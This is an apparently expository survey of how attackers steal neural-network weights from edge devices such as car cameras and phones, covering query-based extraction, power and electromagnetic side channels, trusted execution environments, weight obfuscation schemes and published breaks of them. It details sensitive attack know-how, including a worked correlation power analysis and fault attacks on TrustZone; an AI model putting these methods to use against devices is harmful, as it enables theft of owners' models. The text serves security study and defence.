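The networks that Ito and colleagues recovered chose the same class as the originals on at least 98.4% of random-noise inputs. As Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extraction meets Distillation*, matching predictions do not prove that an attacker has found the right weights. Comparing the weights directly gives stronger evidence. After scaling to length 1, each recovered hidden neuron's weights differed from the true ones by less than 0.00001. But the attack missed neurons that noise activated at most 1% of the time, and some of those might matter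 for real pictures.

### How far this is from deployed models

Other work has begun to remove the remaining assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovers both the architecture and the weights of convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. A convolutional neuron takes input from only a small patch of the image, so its recovered weights are zero everywhere else, and the pattern of zeros reveals the size and spacing of the patches. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude and includes tests on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

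Depth is still an obstacle to extraction. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo show that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the hard-label attack. Observing such a neuron while it is inactive becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They developed a way to recover the neuron's weights from bends in the next layer instead.

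Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle on devices. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers these attacks inapplicable to its own convolutional networks, which are larger and use 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit model should be even harder to extract, because its output changes in steps that obscure the slopes and bends. The attacks also need much finer changes to the input than a camera can typically provide with only 256 brightness levels per pixel. Networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU, common in language models, have no bends, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say their attack would not work on them.

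For some networks, exact recovery is impractical even with full outputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a network with layers only 3k neurons wide can produce a non-zero output on as few as 1 in pᵏ of its possible inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. An attacker may need about pᵏ queries to find one of those inputs. With 256 brightness levels and k = 10, that is about 10²⁴ queries. An inspector who tries to check a sealed model by extracting it faces the same limit.

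### Defences against queries

An owner can reveal less in each answer, falsify some answers or watch for suspicious queries. Revealing less has little effect on the usefulness of a camera that only has to display a sign, and it makes exact recovery much harder, but it does less to stop surrogate training. In the test with 1,000 classes, surrogates trained on only the five highest scores did as well as those trained on all the scores, and Jagielski and colleagues list several attacks that train surrogates from hard labels alone.

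Some defences that Nayan and colleagues survey perturb the scores or give misleading answers to queries that look like an attack. If the perturbed scores still favour the original class, an attacker can use only the class. If the defence adds fresh random noise to every answer, the attacker can repeat the query and average the results. Changing the class would spoil the surrogate's training data, but it would also mislead a driver whenever the defence mistook an ordinary road scene for an attack.

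Query monitoring, which the survey illustrates with the PRADA system, tries to recognise extraction from the pattern of queries. If the model runs on a server, its owner can then suspend the attacker's account. An offline camera would have to detect the attack and respond by itself, using a record that the holder cannot erase by cutting the power or restoring old storage. It could plausibly recognise the billions of noise-like pictures that exact recovery requires, but photographs of road signs look much like the images from normal driving. A limit on the number of answers could work for a phone's face unlock, which runs a few dozen times a day, but a limit of 130,000 answers would shut down an ordinary driver's camera after 72 minutes.

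## Reading a model from power use, radio emissions and timing

Hard-label output and query limits restrict what an attacker can learn from the sign-reading camera's answers, but an attacker with the camera on a workbench can also measure its power use, faint radio emissions and running time. All three depend on the calculation inside, so they reveal something about every step of the network, whereas a query shows only the final answer.

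### Why computation leaks

A chip holds the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers, and it draws a little current whenever a bit in a register flips. Changing 0000 to 0111 flips three bits and takes more current than changing 0000 to 0001. Changing currents also create an electromagnetic field, which a probe near the chip can pick up. Researchers mostly model this leakage using either the Hamming weight of a number, which is how many of its bits are 1, or the Hamming distance between two numbers, which is how many of their bits differ.

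Timing and cache use reveal more about which operations the chip performs. Large layers take longer than small ones, and some activation functions take longer than others. The cache is a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. A hostile program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for the network to run, and time how long that data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the network used. This attack needs only a program on the device, while electromagnetic measurements usually need a probe close to the chip.

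### Recovering the architecture

A model's architecture contains much less secret information than its weights. The architecture may consist of a few dozen choices, while an image classifier often has millions of weights. Many owners also start from a published design.

A network's layers can be easy to see in a recording of a device's radio emissions. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) measured the emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. The network's two layers appeared as separate bursts of activity, and the signal dropped almost to zero between the stages of each layer. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines such emissions with timing to tell architectures apart. TPUXtract targets Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices.

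*InferNet* (2023) identifies a model's design from coarser information, using only summary statistics about the functions that a graphics chip ran and the resources they used. It picked the correct design family out of 21 every time, but accuracy fell to 75% across different graphics chips. Choosing from a list of known families is easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar design.

Huang and colleagues describe two attacks on models for phones. Liu and Wang measured the power use of open-source models, trained a predictor on the measurements, and used it to infer the architecture of a running model. DeepCache applies the cache method to compiled models and infers the type and settings of each operation. Huang and colleagues also list "optimized weights" among DeepCache's results, but describe its purpose as stealing the architecture.

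### Guessing one weight

Correlation analysis recovers weights one at a time. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight w by an input x that the attacker knows, and its power use rises with the number of 1s in the product's binary form. The attacker measures the power for six inputs and tries three guesses for w. With a guess of 5 and an input of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the attacker predicts four 1s.

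| Input x | Measured power | Predicted 1s if w = 3 | If w = 5 | If w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 14.2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 11 | 14.8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The last row compares each column of predictions p with the measurements m:

ρ = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²),

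where p̄ and m̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The attacker keeps the guess of 5. They do not need to know how much power the rest of the chip uses, as long as it stays constant, because a constant does not affect the correlation.

A guess of 10 would tie with 5, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* found a similar near-tie for the first weight in each sum when the weights were 16-bit decimals. The right guess still scored highest in noise-free simulations, but a little noise could hide the difference.

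A neuron adds up many products, so the chip keeps a running total:

s₁ = w₁x₁, s₂ = s₁ + w₂x₂, s₃ = s₂ + w₃x₃, and so on.

Once the attacker has w₁, they can calculate s₁ and use the leakage from s₂ to find w₂. As in the query attacks, they then work through the network layer by layer. Guessing nine 16-bit weights one at a time takes at most 9 × 65,536 attempts, while guessing them all together could take up to 2¹⁴⁴.

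On a real chip, many other bits flip at the same moment, so the right guess might have a correlation of only 0.01. After N traces, an unrelated guess has a correlation of around 1/√N by chance. With 10,000 traces that is also 0.01, and the attacker can't tell the right guess from the wrong ones. With a million traces the chance correlation falls to 0.001, and the attacker can identify the right guess. Halving the right guess's correlation therefore roughly quadruples the number of traces needed. An attacker who can repeat the same input can also average out much of the noise before comparing guesses.

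### From one weight to a layer

Batina and others introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in 2019 with CSI-NN. They recovered the architecture and weights of small networks from the emissions of microcontrollers, the simple processors found in sensors and appliances. The chips ran at 20 and 84 MHz, far slower than a phone's processor. Several early attacks recovered decimal weights only to limited precision.

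Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of a weight on a microcontroller. They first loaded 500 random sets of weights onto the board and recorded 50,000 traces to learn what each Hamming weight looks like in the power signal. They then fixed the weights and attacked one, recovering it 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The target was the first weight in a network with only 67 weights, and the program signalled the start of each run. The researchers also used the same physical board for learning and attack, whereas a thief would have to learn on one device and attack another.

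Graphics chips are harder targets because they run many calculations at once. The table compares the main results.

| Work | Chip and number format | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller, 32-bit | 50,000 to learn, 263 to attack | 1 weight |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, 16-bit | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | Up to 3 million | 316 parameters in one layer |
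| Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 weights in one layer |

For *BarraCUDA*, collecting the traces from the Jetson Nano took 10 days, and the analysis then took six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take 11 years on one graphics card, though an attacker could divide the work among many cards.

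In the 8-bit model on the newer chip, one instruction adds four products at once, so the leakage depends on four weights, which have 2³² possible combinations. In the first layer, an attacker can isolate one weight by setting the other three inputs to zero. This is much harder in deeper layers because their inputs come from earlier layers, and the researchers stopped after the first layer.

*Kraken* attacks the specialised circuits that graphics chips use for most neural-network calculations. These circuits apply the same weight to many inputs at once, so the attack predicts the combined leakage from all of them. In one example, combining three moments in the recording that depended on the same weight reduced the number of traces needed to about 10,000.

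The same researchers also picked up emissions from a desktop graphics card running a small language model, using an antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven preceding weights, and used 2 million traces to rank 5,106 candidate values for the eighth. The true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. These results are evidence that weights leak at a distance, but the researchers do not consider the attack practical.

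### Why whole models are harder

*BarraCUDA* used networks with random weights and analysed each weight using the true values of the earlier weights and inputs, so mistakes could not build up. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which shares three authors with it, simulated the same conditions and added noise until the results matched *BarraCUDA*'s. At that noise level, the attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's. The researchers then switched to a trained network with ordinary pictures and let mistakes carry forward. With 12.24 million traces, the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's.

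Trained networks are hard to recover even without noise. The same researchers simulated an attacker who sees the exact Hamming distance at every step. Such an attacker can recover a key from AES, a standard cipher, with fewer than 10 traces, but needed 5,000 to match the accuracy of an eight-layer image classifier and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000.

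Rounding is one reason. The next 16-bit floating-point number after 8 is about 8.008, so adding either 0.001 or 0.002 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8. Two neighbouring guesses for a weight then predict the same leakage. The camera's 8-bit model might be easier to attack in this respect, because integer sums do not round like this, but the researchers did not test integer models. Another reason is that values in deeper layers vary less between pictures, so the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to compare. Realistic pictures worked much better than random noise because they produced more varied values.

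A thief may not need to recover every weight exactly. The 5,000-trace copy of the eight-layer network was as accurate as the original, though even 150,000 traces did not recover all the original's weights exactly. A partial copy is also useful. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest on labelled pictures, they needed less training data than when starting from scratch, and adversarial examples made on the resulting model worked better against the original.

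Physical measurements can also aid the query attacks on ReLU networks. According to the same paper, Coqueret and others (2026) used electromagnetic emissions to tell whether individual neurons were active, which hard-label answers do not reveal directly. But nobody had yet extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from an edge device.

### Masking

Nvidia acknowledged the findings in *BarraCUDA* and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices. That advice does not help a model owner whose customer is the attacker, and shielding the case helps little because the customer can open it.

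Masking splits each secret value into random shares. A weight of 5 might be 12 and −7 in one run, and −3 and 8 in the next. The chip multiplies each share separately:

wx = w₁x + w₂x, where w = w₁ + w₂.

Each share looks random alone, so a prediction based on the value 5 no longer matches the power use at any single moment. The step that sets negative values to zero is harder to mask, because neither share shows whether their sum is negative. Oesch and colleagues point out that masking has to cover such steps and memory transfers as well as the multiplications.

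They also cite masked designs by Dubey and others that increase the area-delay product by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. This product is the size of the circuit multiplied by its running time, so a circuit that is 2.5 times as large and takes twice as long has five times the area-delay product. An attacker can still defeat masking with the well-known method of combining measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share, although this usually takes many more traces.

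For 16-bit models, Horvath and colleagues suggest a defence with lower overhead, in which each running total starts from the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker must then guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³². This would slow the attack, but the researchers consider a search of that size feasible with enough computing power.

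### Shuffling

Shuffling performs the same operations in a random order on each run. If a neuron has nine multiplications, the one the attacker wants happens at a given moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation at that moment falls to about a ninth, so the attack needs about 81 times as many traces as without shuffling. An attacker can reduce this to about nine times as many by adding up the signal from all nine moments, because the sum always contains the right multiplication but has about nine times the noise variance.

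The shuffled order can also leak. Oesch and colleagues cite work that recovers it from side-channel traces, which lets an attacker undo the shuffling. They conclude that the random-number generator and the scheduler need as much protection as the model. BlackJack, one of the papers they cite, proposes moving the shuffling into hardware.

Masking and shuffling are both difficult to add to an accelerator already on the market. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that masking requires changes to the circuits and that shuffling assumes operations run one after another, whereas parallel chips run many at once.

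### Changing the weights between runs

A device could also reorder and rescale its network's neurons each time it starts, in ways that leave the network's answers unchanged. Oesch and colleagues consider this promising but weaker than masking. Reordering moves the weights without hiding them, and rescaling by positive numbers preserves their signs. The method can also fail when the device rounds its numbers, and it changes the model's hash, so a simple check of the file no longer works.

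Changing the weights only at startup leaves enough time for an attack. At 30 frames a second, the camera takes under three hours to run its model 300,000 times, the higher average in *Kraken*. As with DynaMO's rescaling, a thief who recovers the rearranged weights still has a working sign recogniser. Changing the weights for every picture would be safer but take more computation and storage.

Kurian and colleagues adapted this idea for the Edge TPU. They trained several versions of each layer so that any combination works, and the device randomly picks one version of each layer for every run. To measure leakage, they compared traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. This comparison gives a score, t, and a value above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak.

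In a two-layer network with two versions of each layer, the second layer's peak t-score fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's fell only from 155 to 152. Running the network took 3.4 times as long. With eight versions trained to be very different from one another, most of the second layer's t-scores were below 4.5, while the first layer's still peaked at 42. This last test used 20,000 traces, and t-scores grow with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4.5 would become about 10 with 100,000.

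The researchers did not try to steal the protected weights, and the design has two weaknesses that such an attempt could exploit. First, the Edge TPU's software requires fixed weights in convolutional layers, so the chip computes every version of each such layer in random order and multiplies all but one of the results by zero. Every version therefore still leaks in every run, and the protection resembles shuffling two or three items. Second, any combination of versions works, so a thief needs only one version of each layer.

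The smallest devices have the fewest options for defence. In a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, Huckelberry and others consider masking computationally infeasible for machine learning on microcontrollers, but secure boot and locks on reading the memory practical. These two measures protect the stored model but don't reduce leakage through power use or emissions. Microcontrollers also tend to run slowly and perform one operation at a time, which makes their leakage easier to measure than a graphics chip's.

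## Running the model inside protected hardware

An owner can keep thieves from copying the decrypted sign-reading model out of memory by running all of it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If the TEE returns only the predicted class, the device holder can only query the model and see its hard-label output.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, treat this as the best protection a TEE can offer. To check that hard-label output was realistic, they examined 24 popular Android apps covering eight kinds of task, and all of them gave the user only the predicted label.

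The obstacle to running everything in a TEE is speed. Zhang and colleagues cite a slowdown of up to 50 times. Their own tests of three image classifiers on a desktop computer gave slowdowns of about 38 to 76 times, because the TEE used the main processor while the unprotected models used a graphics card. Suppose the camera's accelerator can only just handle 30 frames a second. Slowed 50 times, it would process one frame every 1.7 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 46 metres in that time. Secure memory is also scarce. In *SPOILER*, Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested on a Jetson Orin board with 48 MB of secure memory, and protecting just two layers of a network often exhausted it.

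### Protecting some of the layers

Partitioning divides a model between the TEE and an ordinary accelerator. DarkneTZ, a design from 2020, puts the last layers in the TEE and leaves the earlier ones exposed. Other designs protect the first layers, random layers or the largest weights. Their designers mostly assumed that a thief would learn little more from the exposed part than from querying the model.

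Zhang and colleagues showed that a thief can fill in the hidden part of a model if the owner adapted it from a public pretrained model. Many of the weights stay close to their public values during adaptation. The thief identifies the public model, copies the exposed private weights into it, and keeps the public weights where the TEE hides the private ones. The thief then trains this hybrid on labels obtained by querying the device. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

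The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on small pictures of animals and vehicles.

| Design | What the TEE protects | Accuracy of the thief's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% |
| SOTER | A random fifth of the layers, with the others rescaled | 92.6% |
| ShadowNet | The steps between layers, with the exposed weights disguised | 91.6% |
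| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights | 89.9% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 19.9% |

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, surrogates stolen from the five designs were on average 3.76 to 4.28 times as accurate as those trained with the whole model hidden. Those multiples depend heavily on how well the attacker does without any exposed weights. In a similar test by Kang and colleagues, with the same classifier and images, an attacker using only the public model and labels reached 57.6% accuracy, compared with 19.9% in the first test. The exposed weights still helped a great deal, since the surrogate stolen from DarkneTZ reached 89.9%.

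Moving more layers into the TEE helps, but the amount needed is large and hard to predict. In adjustable designs, Zhang and colleagues had to put 82% to 95% of the computation in the TEE, on average, to match the protection of hiding the whole model. With one network, the design that protects the last layers needed 39% of the computation in the TEE for two datasets and 100% for the other two. An owner would have to simulate the theft of each new model to find the right setting.

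### Training the private part separately

Partitioning fails because private training changes weights throughout the network, so any exposed layer reveals some of what the network learned from the owner's data. TEESlice, designed by Zhang and colleagues, therefore separates the public and private parts before training rather than after. The owner takes a public network and attaches small extra layers, called slices, that carry information between its layers. Private training adjusts only the slices and leaves the public network unchanged. The owner then removes the least important slices in batches, retraining as needed to keep accuracy within 1% of the target.

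On the device, the TEE runs the slices and the steps between layers, such as setting negative values to zero. The accelerator runs the public network's large multiplications. It would see the intermediate results, so the TEE adds a fresh random mask r to each input h before sending it out. For a linear layer g, the TEE recovers the answer from

g(h) = g(h + r) − g(r).

The TEE can also check that the accelerator calculated correctly. For a layer with weights W, the TEE generates a secret random vector s and computes Ws in advance. When the accelerator returns a result y for the input h, the TEE tests whether ys = h(Ws). This test takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong result is very unlikely to pass it.

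TEESlice ran about 5% of the computation in the trusted execution environment (TEE). Surrogate models stolen from it were on average 1.23 times as accurate as surrogates trained with the whole model hidden. It ran 6 to 47 times faster than a model entirely inside the TEE, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected one. The models lost 0.34% of their accuracy on average, excluding one small network that gained accuracy.

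Each mask needs its own g(r), which takes as much work to compute as the layer itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the TEE compute these values in advance, or that the owner supply them. A phone has plenty of idle time between face unlocks to compute them in advance, but a camera that processes 30 frames a second all day has almost none.

*TensorShield*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), is a later design that applies partitioning to models the owner has already trained. It scores each block of weights by its effect on the model's decisions and by how far private training shifted the model's attention between parts of a picture. It then protects blocks, highest scores first, until a simulated thief does at most one percentage point better than with the whole model hidden. On average, it ran 5.85 times faster than designs that shield all layers. The guarantee depends on the strength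 of the simulated attack, and a better attack could make use of the blocks left unprotected.

### Disguising the exposed weights

Obfuscation lets the accelerator work with all of the private weights, but in disguised form. For a layer with input X and weights W, the TEE releases a disguised matrix O(W). The accelerator multiplies it by the input and returns X·O(W), and the TEE undoes the disguise to restore XW. (With the input written on the left, each column of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron.)

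Adding a matrix R of random numbers to the weights W would hide them well. The TEE would release W + R to the accelerator, which would multiply it by the input X, and the TEE would then subtract XR from the result. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so using the accelerator would save the TEE no work. Practical schemes need masks that take little computation to remove.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that seven published schemes build their obfuscation from only four operations.

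| Operation | Released matrix | How the TEE restores XW | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask: change a few entries | W + S | Subtract XS | Almost every entry |
| Low-rank mask: add a matrix ABᵀ, where A and B have only a few columns | W + L | Subtract (XA)Bᵀ | Everything outside a few directions |
| Column permutation: shuffle the columns | WΠ | Put the results back in order | Every column, in a new place |
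| Column scaling: multiply each column by a number | WD | Divide each result by its number | Every column's direction |

Combining the operations in any order gives a matrix of the form

O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ.

For example, shuffling twice is equivalent to a single shuffle, and scaling a low-rank mask gives another low-rank mask. An attack that defeats this general form should therefore defeat every scheme built from the four operations.

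### Matching the columns to a public model

A small example shows what shuffling and scaling leave exposed. Suppose a layer's private weights have the columns (1, 2) and (3, 4). The TEE multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them:

W = [1 3; 2 4], O(W) = [6 3; 8 6],

where a semicolon separates the rows. For the input (1, 1), the accelerator returns (14, 9). The TEE swaps the two numbers and divides by 3 and 2, which gives (3, 7), the same answer as the original weights.

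A thief sees the columns (6, 8) and (3, 6). Scaling has changed their lengths but not their directions, so the ratio of the second entry to the first is still 1.33 in one column and 2 in the other. Suppose the owner started from a public model whose columns were (1.1, 1.9) and (2.9, 4.1), with ratios of 1.73 and 1.41. The column (6, 8) is closest in ratio to (2.9, 4.1), and (3, 6) is closest to (1.1, 1.9), so the thief can undo the swap.

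The thief then shrinks each exposed column to the length of its public partner. That gives about (3.01, 4.02) and (0.98, 1.96), very close to the private weights. A little training on labels from the device can correct the remaining errors. A column in a real layer may have 768 entries, and unrelated columns usually point in very different directions, so the matches are much clearer than in this two-dimensional example.

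ArrowMatch, the attack on disguised language models mentioned earlier, works in this way. Its inventors also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, that changes the directions before shuffling. It replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers for that column and v is a secret vector shared by the whole layer. The TEE can remove the mask cheaply because it has to multiply the input by only one extra vector.

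ArrowCloak's weakness is the shared vector, v. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that estimates v from the released columns, all of which contain some multiple of it. The attack removes the part that lies along v from both the released columns and the public model's columns. It then finds the best one-to-one matching between the two sets and fits the remaining numbers. It needs no queries or training data.

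Liu and colleagues matched 99.92% to 100% of the columns in six tests. Their reconstructed classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. They also tried strengthening ArrowCloak with more shared vectors. With 512 vectors instead of 64, the attack still matched 99.98% of a language model's columns, but the reconstructed model's agreement with the original fell from 95.5% to 48%. A stronger mask therefore protects the model, but it creates much more work for the TEE.

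ArrowCloak's designers based their mathematical argument for its security on Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Such an argument must show that anyone able to break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the designers only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations to resemble that problem, which does not show that breaking the scheme is hard.

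### Collapse

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the general form (W + S + L)DΠ. Several schemes change the disguise every few runs to stop a thief from accumulating information, but Collapse uses the different versions of the disguised matrix to separate the weights from the masks.

Its first stage works out which columns in two versions come from the same private column. Suppose each low-rank mask spans two directions and the thief takes 32 columns from each version. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, the 64 columns span only 36 directions, 32 from the weights and two from each mask. If the sets differ by one private column, they span 37. The thief swaps columns in and out until the count falls to 36, pairs each column in one set with its match in the other, and extends the matching to the rest of the layer.

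In the second stage, the thief uses the matched versions to find the directions that the low-rank masks occupy, then subtracts the masks. Four versions are enough. In the third stage, as in the 2×2 example, the thief matches the columns to those of the public model by direction and estimates their lengths. Entries that are unusually different from the public weights probably belong to the sparse mask, so the thief replaces them with the public values. The thief then completes the surrogate by training it on a small set of labelled examples, at most 1% of the original training set.

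Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task. The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy.

| Protection | Operations | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (weights open) | None | 91.1% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 90.6% |
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
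| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and permutation | 90.3% |
| General form | All four | 90.0% |
| Weights hidden completely | Not applicable | 62.5% |

These figures come from one run per combination, but the gap of about 28 percentage points between the attacked schemes and a hidden model is too large and consistent to be chance. The disguises do stop an attacker who starts from the disguised weights unchanged, which gave an accuracy of only about 40%, worse than ignoring them. The tests covered only each scheme's disguise for the weights, so other safeguards in a complete system might still slow an attacker down.

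The proposed repair adds two operations. The first mixes two private columns into each released column, so no column keeps its original direction. The second also mixes the rows and changes the input to match. With the repair in place, the unchanged Collapse attack's surrogate accuracy fell to an average of 62.2% over nine combinations, about the same as with the weights hidden.

That average hides some leakage. On one task, the surrogate reached 66.9% with the disguised weights and 51.2% without them. On other tasks the disguised weights made the surrogate worse, but a real thief could ignore them there. Taking the better approach for each task gives an average of about 66%. Zhou and colleagues did not design an attack for the repaired scheme and do not claim that it is secure in general. Earlier schemes also resisted the attacks available at the time, so the 62.2% is weak evidence about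 what a determined thief could achieve.

Speed may be as serious a problem as security. In the prototype, one block of a small language model took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak, and the graphics card's calculations accounted for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds of each. Disguising, moving and restoring the data took the rest. A more polished program would be faster, but these schemes make sense only if those steps take less time than the calculation they save.

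### Reusing secret masks

Some obfuscation schemes are vulnerable even when the thief has no public model to compare with. TransLinkGuard, for example, shuffles the weights and masks the data it sends to the accelerator. Because computing the effect of a new mask each time would be slow, a practical version prepares a small set of masks and their effects in advance, then combines them in random proportions.

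*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that these combinations are not random enough. With ten prepared masks, every mask the TEE uses is a mixture of the same ten vectors. A thief who records enough messages can work out the space those mixtures occupy and use what lies outside it to recover the secret shuffle and then the weights. Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for a language model with 8 billion weights.

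The same shortcut undermines checks on the accelerator's work. SOTER and TSQP hide test inputs among the real ones and compare the results with known answers. Because those test inputs are also mixtures of a few prepared vectors, an attacker can recognise them, return correct answers for them and falsify the other results. Saini and colleagues assume a perfect TEE, so better hardware isolation would not solve the problem. Fresh masks would solve it, but they bring back the overhead that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

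### Designs that the breaks do not cover

The 2026 attacks leave several designs untested. TEESlice exposes only public weights, so matching its exposed columns to a public model reveals nothing private. GroupCover mixes whole groups of columns, which hides their directions better than scaling does. Zhou and colleagues did not attack GroupCover, but they suspect that a public model would help a thief guess the groups, because GroupCover groups columns by the distances between them. They did not attack ShadowNet either, though Zhang and colleagues had already recovered 95% of its disguised weights.

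*Amulet*, by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), disguises each weight matrix on both sides with matrices full of random numbers:

O(W) = P⁻¹WQ.

Every released entry then depends on the whole private matrix, so no column keeps its direction. Q from one disguised layer cancels against Q⁻¹ in the next, so the data has to enter the TEE only twice, once to mask the input and once to unmask the result. The model ran 2.8 to 4.8 times slower than without protection.

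Mao and colleagues give a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the weights. The steps between layers would be a harder test, because they do not work on values mixed in this way. Amulet converts the mixture into a shuffle for those steps. With the GELU function, common in language models, this leaves the network's true intermediate values in ordinary memory, out of order and among other numbers, and an attacker would probably start with them.

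SPOILER makes the exposed part of the model useless on its own. The main network runs on the accelerator and a small private branch runs inside the TEE, and their combined output is the answer. Training rewards correct answers from the combination and wrong answers from the main network alone. The combined models were mostly about as accurate as ordinary ones. An attacker who started from the exposed ResNet-18 weights got a surrogate with 12.4% accuracy on the animal and vehicle pictures.

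That 12.4% overstates the protection, because a thief can ignore the spoiled weights and train the public model on the device's labels. This gives the thief the 57.6% that Kang and colleagues report for a fully hidden model. Realistically, SPOILER may match complete hiding with much less overhead, provided that no better attack can repair the spoiled network.

*MirageNet*, by Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), breaks image filters into pieces and adds decoys. In the version described step by step, it subtracts the same combination of patterns from every filter in a layer, so the difference between two released filters equals the difference between the originals, except that the input channels are shuffled. This resembles the shared vector that exposed ArrowCloak. The abstract reports a 16% saving in overhead next to a placeholder for the actual figure, so that number deserves little weight.

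### Accelerators with a protected mode

All these compromises arise because the accelerator is outside the TEE. If it can work inside, the owner can hide the whole model without losing most of the speed. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell server chips have such a mode, but Liu and colleagues say mature support is largely limited to server hardware. A car camera or phone is therefore unlikely to have it.

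In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with the hardware on an inexpensive single-board computer. They used TrustZone, the TEE built into many Arm processors, which can assign memory and attached devices to its protected side. Their system gives the TEE control of the board's neural accelerator while the language model runs, then returns control to ordinary apps.

A full driver for the accelerator has about 60,000 lines of code, and putting all of it in the TEE would create many opportunities for bugs. The researchers therefore left scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver. A protected driver of about 1,000 lines starts the model's calculations and controls access to them.

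Memory was the other difficulty, because an 8-bit model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 GB, which a phone cannot reserve permanently. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the system can fetch and decrypt the next ones while the accelerator works on the current ones. The first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average to appear than with a similarly optimised model outside the TEE, and later words came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

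With overhead that low, an owner has little reason to expose disguised weights. The result also means that inspectors may realistically have only query access to language models on phones, as well as to small models that fit easily in a TEE. It may not apply to every device, because the tests covered only one type of board and the design requires changes to the system software that normally only a device maker can install.

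### Attacks on the protected hardware

Every design in this section assumes that an attacker cannot extract secrets from the TEE, and most of the papers explicitly exclude side channels. An attacker who holds the device may be able to extract those secrets.

One way to attack protected hardware is to cause faults in it. In 2017, Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo demonstrated CLKSCREW, an attack on TrustZone in a Nexus 6 phone that needed only control of the operating system. Phones let software adjust the processor's speed and voltage to save energy, and those settings also affect the protected side. The researchers pushed them beyond safe limits at the right moment, which caused errors in protected calculations. They worked out a secret encryption key from the errors, and also got the TEE to accept code that its maker had not signed. Either result could expose a model, since an attacker could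 decrypt its file or load a program to copy it.

An attacker could also, in principle, record the decrypted weights by attaching probes to the wires between the processor and the memory. TrustZone blocks other software from protected memory but doesn't encrypt what is stored there, and Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory for that reason. Probing the wires takes the equipment and skill of the laboratory attacker described earlier. Many phones also stack the memory directly on top of the processor, which makes the wires hard to reach.

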